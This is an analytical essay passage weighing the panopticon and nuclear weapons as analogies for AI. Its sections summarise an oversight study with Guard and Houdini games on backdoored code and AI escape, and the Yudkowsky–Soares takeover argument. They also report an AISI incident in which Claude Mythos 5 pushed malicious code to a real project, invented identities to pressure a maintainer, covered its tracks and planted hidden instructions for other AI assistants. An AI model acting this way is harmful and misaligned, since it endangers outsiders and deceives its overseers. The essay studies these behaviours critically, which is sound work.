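This is good evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government suppress unrest, but weaker evidence that it disciplines people. Beraja and colleagues mention that police can use the technology to identify new faces at a protest, track suspects in their daily lives, or deter people from joining in, and their data cannot separate these uses. Unrest could fall because police detain would-be protesters, even if surveillance has not changed how people think.

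They also found that cameras without the AI did not effectively suppress unrest. Passers-by can see a camera but not the software behind it, so if the appearance of being watched were enough, the cameras should have had some effect by themselves. The real chance of being identified seems to matter, either because people learn what the police can do or because the police arrest them. Either explanation fits Bentham's insistence on real watching better than it fits the popular idea that an empty tower would be enough.

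A direct test of belief would change what people think about surveillance without changing the surveillance itself. Something close to this happened in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had been collecting internet traffic for years, and the public learned of it that month.

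Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He chose them using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media. The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted separate trends to the months before and after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. His main analysis left out the article on Hamas, because its readership soared during two wars in Gaza. Views of the remaining articles dropped at once by just under 25%, and slow growth turned into slow decline. Anyone who stayed away was giving up a legal activity.

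The disclosures could account for only about ten percentage points of the drop, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but pointed out that he had counted only desktop visits, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. Penney had also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

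Penney's findings later became evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired a statistician to answer them. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that views of the articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before anybody had heard of Snowden. He suggested that the Boston Marathon bombing that April might explain the peak. He also found no long-term decline in figures running to 2018. Salzberg and Penney were working for opposing sides, but the objection about timing rests on the monthly counts, not on a choice of statistical model. Penney can partly answer it with his comparison group, since articles about domestic security agencies, which should worry readers less, showed no statistically significant drop. An earlier study of Google searches also found a fall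 of about 5% for sensitive terms. A modest chill in the summer of 2013 therefore remains plausible, but the evidence for a lasting one is poor.

### Monitoring at work

Researchers can run cleaner experiments in workplaces and laboratories, because they can decide who does the watching. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 157 students to meet on Zoom and invent themes for an amusement park. Some students believed an AI was monitoring them, and others believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, both groups received a message saying they weren't producing enough ideas. The students then spent five minutes alone thinking up attractions for the park.

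Students monitored by the AI came up with 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 for those monitored by a human. When asked for comments on the study, 30.9% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The human monitor had spoken to the students while the AI sent text, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people, this time with both monitors silently present and sending the same written messages. The gap was smaller, with the AI group averaging 6.18 ideas and the human group 7.74.

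Monitoring that is meant to produce more ideas but produces fewer has failed as discipline. Schlund and Zitek read the result as resistance by people who felt they had lost some of their autonomy. That explains the complaints better than the output, since in the second experiment the students' sense of autonomy did not predict how many ideas they had. The "AI" was also just a Zoom account that the researchers had set up. Every student was monitored, so the experiments compare two kinds of monitor, and we can't tell from them whether an AI monitor gets more out of people than no monitor.

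The purpose of the monitoring also matters. In a further experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person reviewed their calls. Participants expected to feel less autonomy under the algorithm when the review was meant to evaluate them, but not when it was meant to help them improve. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had argued that people may prefer tracking by software alone because no human is there to judge them. Both could be right if people dislike being judged, with consequences, by something they expect to misunderstand them.

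That expectation can lead people to suppress even innocent behavior. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who took exams under software that checked for signs of cheating: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." She may never have considered cheating, but she avoided any movement the software might flag as cheating. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) draw on a survey of 435 people in Europe who do small paid tasks online. They argue that whether such workers comply, change what they do or resist depends partly on "decontextualization", meaning that the system judges their data without information about the circumstances behind it.

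Conforming to a watcher's supposed wishes can also make people worse at their jobs. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. Those who knew that a human-resources specialist could see how often they relied on the AI did so 14% less than workers whose choices stayed private. Their accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower, even though the specialist could see that too. The watcher was a person, so the study doesn't test AI as a monitor. But it is the closest of these experiments to Foucault's idea of people who regulate themselves, because the workers relied less on the AI without being told to, guessing that a good worker wouldn't need it.

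### Surveillance that people do not notice

All these studies concern people who knew, or thought they knew, that they were being watched. Several surveillance theorists argue that this is no longer typical.

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze made the argument early, in his short 1990 essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control*. He thought the closed institutions Foucault described, such as the prison, school and factory, were breaking down and giving way to control that follows people around in the open and adjusts to them continuously. He borrowed an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who had imagined a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card that may not work on a given day or between certain hours. The system can let residents through or keep them out without having to train them or make them feel guilty.

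The sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson argued in *The Surveillant Assemblage* (2000) that surveillance has no single central tower and that nobody designed it as a whole. Shops, banks, hospitals and police forces each collect information for their own reasons, and other organisations later combine it into what the two called a "data double", a profile that stands in for the person. A lender who rejects an application because of such a profile has no interest in reforming the applicant, who may never find out what the profile contained.

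In *The Viewer Society* (1997), the Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen pointed out that Foucault wrote about the few watching the many and ignored television, which allows the many to watch the few. He called this the synopticon. Mathiesen accepted that surveillance by the authorities had grown enormously, but he thought much of it was secret and so poorly suited to shaping people's minds. If anything was teaching people to control themselves, he argued, it was the mass media, which people chose to watch and enjoyed.

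The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff extended the argument to the smartphone era in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that technology companies record what people do online, use the records to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions, which become more valuable if the company can also nudge people towards the predicted behaviour. Her best-known example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around looking for imaginary creatures. Restaurants and shops paid the game's maker to attract players to their premises. Players changed their routes because they were following the game, without adopting anyone's standard of good conduct.

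Hidden surveillance cannot deter people, however thorough it is, because they think the chance of being detected is close to zero. It can still harm them, because a company or government can act on what it learns. Secret rules cannot deter people either. The police platform in Xinjiang could flag a household for using too much electricity, and people cannot obey a rule like that unless they know it exists. Once people learn that such a system is operating, it is no longer hidden, and they may grow cautious about everything.

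The theorists seem to be right about advertising, credit scoring and much of what data brokers do. The panopticon is a poor analogy for these practices, and using it may mislead people into thinking they have little to worry about if they don't feel watched.

### People who know that someone is watching

The theorists were describing the typical consumer, but many people under surveillance are in a different position. An offender with a tag on his ankle knows who put it there and what will happen if he breaks his curfew. Zuboff herself had used the comparison in this narrower way in "The Information Panopticon", a chapter of her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) about managers who used computer records to follow their employees' work.

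*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) studies domestic workers in Britain who clean or provide care in homes where the employer has installed smart cameras. Many said that surveillance limited the decisions they could make at work. Workers also feared that the AI features would misinterpret something they did and store the mistake. One carer said that she had lost her autonomy early in her career, under a heavy workload and cameras that detected her movements. Interviews like these can't measure how much people changed, but they describe nearly every part of Bentham's arrangement, including an employer who may or may not be looking. *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance* (2025) considers workers alongside people affected by the prison system, some of whom must carry monitoring apps while on probation or parole.

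The evidence on offenders is stronger, though it concerns DNA rather than AI. In a 2021 paper, Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø studied Denmark's large expansion of its police DNA database and found that adding offenders to it reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42%. Registration raises the chance of detection without increasing the penalty, and knowing they are on file deters offenders even though nobody has to watch them. If AI makes identification similarly reliable for offences that leave no DNA, a comparable effect is quite likely.

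Minorities can also learn that they are targets of surveillance. In 2011 the Associated Press revealed that New York's police had been sending informers into mosques and Muslim student groups. *Mapping Muslims*, a 2013 report by civil rights groups based on 57 interviews, described people who then avoided talking about politics, changed how they dressed or stayed away from the mosque. The police used human informers rather than AI, and the interviewees were not a random sample. Still, their reactions sound much more like Foucault's account of discipline than a Pokémon Go player's behaviour does. They also had far more to fear from learning about the surveillance than the average Wikipedia reader did.

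The panopticon comparison works best where people know about the surveillance, cannot easily leave, and expect a penalty from someone with power over them. These conditions hold in a minority of the situations where AI collects data, including many of the worst ones.

The panopticon analogy has a larger gap, which none of these theorists set out to fill. It assumes that people are in charge of the surveillance. Bentham's inspector takes orders from a governor. In the fuller version of Ellison's forecast that Fortune (2025) printed, AI notices a police officer's misconduct and reports it "to the appropriate person". Even Haggerty and Ericson, who dropped the idea of a central watchtower, assumed that people in banks and police forces would decide what to do with the data. The deterrence calculation also assumes that somebody has chosen the rule and the penalty.

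None of this helps much with AI systems that act against their instructions, which many of those who prefer the nuclear comparison fear. Bentham planned for bad inspectors, but the equipment in the lodge consisted of blinds, screens and a tin tube, so he had no reason to ask what would happen if it began to pursue its own aims.

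## The case for nuclear weapons: AI as a cause of irreversible catastrophe

People who fear that AI systems might pursue aims of their own usually compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than to the panopticon. A bomb has no aims either, so the comparison rests on other similarities. Nuclear physics advanced much faster than leading scientists expected, and it led to weapons whose full use might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. Governments that might have held back feared that a rival wouldn't. Some of the people who built the bomb were frightened by their own work, as some of the people building AI are now.

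### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

Szilard imagined an element whose atoms would split when struck by a neutron, each releasing two neutrons. Two neutrons would become four, then eight. After 80 rounds of doubling there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Since each round takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, the whole process would take less than a millionth of a second.

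He didn't know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the answer in Berlin in late 1938, when their experiments revealed that uranium atoms split. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's remark.

People who apply this story to AI conclude that an eminent expert's dismissal is poor evidence of safety. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collected many such dismissals, including the view that superintelligent machines were hundreds or even thousands of years away. Progress since then has made the longest of those estimates very hard to defend.

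But the story is famous because Rutherford was wrong, and people rarely retell the many occasions when a sceptic was right. Rutherford may not even have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin has argued that he privately took atomic energy more seriously and advised a senior defence official to keep an eye on it. Another part of the case, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out, is that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have expressed existential concerns about the technology. But if Rutherford shows that the leading figures in a field can badly misjudge its future, Hinton and Bengio could be misjudging theirs in the other direction. The safest lesson is that experts' forecasts about a young technology are very uncertain.

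### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, considered whether the heat of an atomic explosion might set off nuclear reactions in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. He called this a "terrible possibility". If those reactions released energy faster than it could escape, they would spread like a fire, and nothing would put them out.

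Oppenheimer discussed the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere with Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, and several physicists worked on the calculation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said they had found ignition "incredibly impossible" well before the 1945 test. Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on whether it would happen.

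In a 1946 report, Manhattan Project scientists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-spreading reaction in the atmosphere. They compared the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot electrons would lose as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react at about the highest rate their size would allow. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extreme temperatures, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but reaching those temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that further work was highly desirable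 because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

The story first included odds in 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

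When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe rejected it: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Compton gives no threshold in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He writes that he and Oppenheimer agreed the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

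Bethe seems to be right that the number did not come from the physicists' calculation, which compared two rates of energy flow and so produced a ratio, not a probability. But there is also some probability that the calculation contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about catastrophic risks in general in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument implies that a disaster is impossible, most of the remaining risk is that the argument is wrong.

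Nuclear scientists did make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the designers expected a 6-megaton blast and got 15 megatons, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it turned out to be a good fuel. This error, a factor of 2.5, is larger than the smallest margin in the ignition report, though the comparison is rough because that report was deliberately pessimistic.

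### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that AI companies make a calculation like Compton's before they release very powerful systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, contains the proposal and defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control.

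The study concerns a method that many AI developers hope to rely on, in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger one. The researchers had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or contain a "Houdini". In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hid a flaw in a computer program and the Guard tried to detect it. In Wargames, the Houdini played a company's AI that was trying to escape, while another model narrated the results. The other two games were the party game Mafia and a debate before a judge.

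The researchers scored the players with the Elo system used in chess. If a Guard has a score of G and a Houdini a score of H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven on average. The researchers measured how quickly each side's skill at each game rose with the models' general ability. They then calculated how well a chain of supervisors would do, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one and the last 400 points above the first in general ability. The chain succeeds only if every supervisor in it does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

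The best achievable success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how a repeated risk accumulates. If an independent test of control with failure probability p occurs at regular intervals, the chance of keeping control halves every log(½) / log(1 − p) intervals. With one test a year, this half-life is about six and a half years if p is 10%, and about 230,000 years if p is three in a million, Compton's supposed threshold.

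A Guardian article, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. The study is too weak to support that as a forecast. The researchers had instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, most of the games were simple, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. They write that the method would estimate the real probability only with more realistic tests. They also note that experts disagree widely. Hinton has given estimates that make loss of control the default outcome, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks the probability is negligible. The calculation depends too much on the choice of game to settle this disagreement yet. The proposal is still useful because it would require a company to estimate the risk numerically, and explain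 its reasoning, before taking it.

### The 2023 statement and the rival's bomb

The nuclear comparison reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called on the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had left Google that month, and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike an open letter published two months earlier, the statement did not propose a remedy. The letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and many people who shared its signatories' concerns disagreed with that proposal.

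The statement also left out how AI might cause extinction and how likely that was. It compares priorities, so somebody could sign it while thinking that the only thing AI has in common with a bomb is the number of people it might kill. The statement shows that the people building AI took the danger seriously, or were at least willing to say so publicly, but it gives almost no support to more specific nuclear parallels.

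Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, supplied those parallels two years later in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They object that comparisons of AI with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI". They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, because all of these add to a country's power and could cause mass destruction. Including chemistry and biology makes the comparison fit better, because a Japanese cult made nerve gas in the 1990s, whereas no private group has ever built a nuclear bomb.

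Much of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is about rivalry between states. Superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up every kind of military research. One state might learn to locate all of an enemy's nuclear submarines, or to shoot down all its missiles, and then have the rest of the world at its mercy. Its rivals could foresee this and might attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think similar fears could lead states to sabotage one another's AI projects, and they base a theory of deterrence on this.

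The case is persuasive about how governments may behave, but the reason for choosing the nuclear comparison is partly circular. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer it because it emphasises national security, so someone who thinks jobs or civil liberties matter more would have the same kind of reason to choose a different comparison.

The history of the bomb also complicates the rule that whoever holds back loses the race. Szilard enlisted Albert Einstein in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb first. According to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up by 1942. The Americans continued, and they bombed Hiroshima after Germany had surrendered. In *The Sky Did Not Burn* (Arrowsmith Press, 2026), the poet Mark Pawlak finds the same reasoning in AI developers who say that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be them. He argues that calling a race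 inevitable helps to make it so. The wartime case partly supports him, since the Americans were racing against a programme that had largely stopped. But they had no reliable way of knowing that, and a government that misjudges a rival's AI project could likewise race against one that has largely stopped, or hold back while the rival continues.

### The extinction argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the strongest version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally and expect every human being to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

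Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and, in doing so, gave them a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners to satisfy that taste. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up with preferences that led it to be helpful in training but later lead it to do something else.

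Almost any such preference would be easier to satisfy with more energy, materials and freedom from interference. A system much cleverer than people could secure these things, and people would die because they were in the way or because the system had used up what they needed to live, even if it did not hate them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how the system would do this, but a novice playing a chess grandmaster can also predict the loss without predicting the moves.

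The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that developers get no second try. Developers can test their safety methods only on a system too weak to take over, but the methods must then work on one that is strong enough. If they fail, nobody will be around to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this problem to nuclear reactors more than to bombs. Engineers can control a reactor only because a small fraction of its neutrons, less than 1%, emerges late. If the reaction grows past that narrow margin, power multiplies faster than any operator can respond, as it did at Chernobyl.

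Critics can reject the argument at several points, most importantly its claim that small failures will not teach developers enough. In a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, the researcher Rohin Shah said he expected AI systems "to fail in not extinction-level ways before they fail in extinction-level ways". He expected people to learn from these failures and thought there was a 90% chance that things would go well by default. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how a future system might fail.

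Reactor history provides some evidence for both sides. Engineers learned a great deal from accidents, but Chernobyl still happened seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. If AI improves gradually and its failures are visible, Shah's view is more plausible. His view is much weaker if a system can detect when it is being tested, because it might then pass every test and fail later.

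### Three different dangers

The nuclear analogy covers several different fears about AI. A government might use AI as a weapon, for instance to shut down an enemy's power grid. AI might help people make weapons, such as a modified virus. Or people might lose control of the AI.

AI used as a weapon closely resembles a bomb. Somebody decides to attack, chooses a target and uses a device to do it, so the usual questions about weapons apply, such as who has them and what would deter their use.

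AI that helps people make weapons resembles a bomb somewhat less. Pawlak recounts how David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot before its release. It explained how to modify a pathogen so that treatments would fail, and planned an attack on a transit system that would kill as many people as possible. Such a chatbot is more like a nuclear weapons scientist willing to answer anyone's questions. Unlike a scientist, a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and anyone who obtains its files can copy it. But a human still intends the harm, so it still makes sense to keep the knowledge and materials away from dangerous people.

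Loss of control does not fit this pattern, because there may be no attacker. The ignition of the atmosphere is a better nuclear counterpart than Hiroshima, since the physicists feared a process that nobody wanted and nobody could stop. This may be why Tegmark took his example from the test in New Mexico. Even so, such a fire would spread by fixed laws, and neither it nor a warhead could adapt to attempts to contain it. An AI system might, for example by finding a way round a lock or persuading a guard.

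### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI changed its approach when people got in its way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

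UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs the models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and invented several identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting over under a new name. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent posted messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge,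 and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, says that no real-world harm resulted.

Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon would first ask who had it. When Yvette Cooper warned about an AI Hiroshima, for example, she spoke of technology that "fell into the wrong hands". In this case a government safety institute, AISI, had the model, with permission to use it and no wish to attack anybody. Keeping the model away from terrorists or rival states would have made no difference. AISI had told Mythos 5 to solve a puzzle, and nobody had told it to deceive people.

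In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how the model responded to evidence that its target was real. They recreated the moment just before it submitted the malicious code, but simulated every response. Long tasks like this one depend on a written summary of earlier work, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample when it resumed the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but 3 of 25 went ahead.

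Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often cited weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated, such as a file of instructions for an AI assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. All the clearly invalid reasons they found were reasons to carry on. They attribute this to training that favours finishing the task, though they call their evidence for this indirect.

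A sceptic could reasonably describe the incident as an industrial accident. AISI had opened the internet connection and disabled the filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. The model was pursuing a goal people had given it, and they stopped it easily, so this was not a full loss of control. But the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so faulty prompts don't fully explain its behaviour. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

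The result for Opus 5.5 is less reassuring than it looks because newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. Nuclear physicists never had this problem, since nitrogen reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, so laboratory results also hold for the atmosphere.

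### The absence of an AI Hiroshima

The most common objection to the nuclear comparison is that governments had seen an atomic bomb destroy a city, whereas nobody has seen AI do anything comparable. Proponents of the comparison answer that it is a mistake to wait for such proof, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy liken to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. They add that safety methods may take longer to develop than AI itself, so even a distant danger can require work now. If the feared event is extinction, the fact that it hasn't happened is also weak evidence against the risk, since nobody would survive to report it.

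That answer rebuts the demand for a catastrophe as proof, but it would work equally well for any imagined disaster, so people who fear AI still have to give reasons for worrying about AI in particular. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared the fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that companies are already putting enormous resources into building more capable systems, which is more like moving everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe.

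Critics can draw a better argument from the ignition story, because Oppenheimer's fear was specific enough to check. Physicists knew which reaction could spread and how hot gas loses energy, and where they lacked data they could assume the worst and still get an answer. Nobody can do this for AI, because there is no agreed unit of capability and no law connecting a model's training to its aims. If researchers assume the worst about a superintelligence, they get extinction every time and learn nothing about how likely it is.

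This is a serious weakness in any claim to know that AI will kill everyone, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, but it doesn't show that going ahead is safe. The rule in Compton's memoir allowed the project to continue only after a firm conclusion that the disaster would not happen, so the lack of a calculation would have counted against building the bomb. Applied strictly, that rule would stop almost any new technology whose dangers are hard to calculate. A more reasonable rule would make the burden of proof heavier as evidence of a specific mechanism accumulates. The Mythos 5 incident is evidence of one part of the mechanism, a model that pursues its task past the limits people meant it to respect, but not that such a model could defeat a determined effort to stop it.

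### Everyday harms and private owners

The nuclear analogy makes people consider how many could die, whether the harm would be reversible, and how fear of a rival can make cautious people reckless. The panopticon is a weaker analogy for these concerns because it has little to do with mass death or competition between states.

The nuclear analogy is much less helpful for the ordinary uses of AI. Pawlak, who grew up during the Cold War, writes that a bomb "looked like what it was". AI arrives as a tutor or a scheduling assistant, and he worries more about people gradually handing over their judgement to it than about a sudden disaster. Accounts that begin with the destruction of a city leave out the worker dismissed by her employer's software and the man stopped by police because of a faulty match.

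Talk of extinction also obscures how unequal the danger from nuclear weapons has been. Fallout from the American Castle Bravo test landed on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, who had no say in the test. AI's harms are uneven too, and a warning about humanity as a whole gives no reason to ask who is already bearing them.

Ownership is the other large difference. Governments built the first atomic bombs and kept them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that many of the world's most powerful corporations are financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The general in charge of the original Manhattan Project took orders from a president, while the heads of these companies answer mainly to their investors.

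## Whether nuclear controls can be carried over to AI

Governments eventually brought nuclear weapons under some control, and people have now proposed AI versions of most of their methods. After 1945, governments considered putting the world's uranium under international ownership. They later founded an inspection agency, signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and deterred one another with threats of retaliation. Someone who rejects the argument that AI will cause extinction might still want to copy one of these methods.

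*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history or theory. Hatz searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and followed up the reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, but left out those that barely engaged with that case, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing law to AI weapons.

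The works cover four areas. Some are about the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but there were no rules for it. Others are about strategy between rival states, or about international institutions and treaties. The newest are about how countries regulate their own nuclear power stations.

That last group gets the least attention in public debate, but its lessons may be the easiest to use. Nuclear regulators expect a reactor's operator to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. Another work examines nuclear liability law, which directs claims to the operator, often caps them, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A country could adopt either idea without a rival's agreement. Measurement is again the weak point, because engineers can estimate how often a cooling pump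 fails but have no such figure for an AI model.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, warnings about what failed, and precedents that make bold proposals easier to discuss. The finding is plausible, but the sample favours it, because works that found no nuclear lessons for AI were unlikely to be included. A precedent that makes a proposal easier to discuss also doesn't show that the proposal would work.

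### The plan to own the uranium

The boldest precedent dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by Oppenheimer how the world might control atomic energy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants started from the view that inspections would not be enough. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so an inspector in a national plant would have to work out the government's intentions.

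The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use, while countries could run power stations and do research under licence. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left holding all of them if the arrangement collapsed. It would also do its own advanced research, because Oppenheimer's group thought that a body limited to policing would not know enough to recognise a threat.

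The plan relied on two mistaken technical beliefs. The consultants thought they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which is not possible. They also thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out that this made controlling the mines unworkable. Even if Stalin had accepted the plan, it would probably have needed redesigning within a decade.

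The United States never offered that version to Stalin's government. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 removed the great powers' veto in atomic matters, promised swift punishment for violators and returned most mining to private companies. It also called for a survey of Soviet resources at the start, but let the United States keep its bombs until the system was running. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then abandoned the plan, losing little.

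Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. The Americans could not accept that without a way to check for secret production. In December 1946 ten members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

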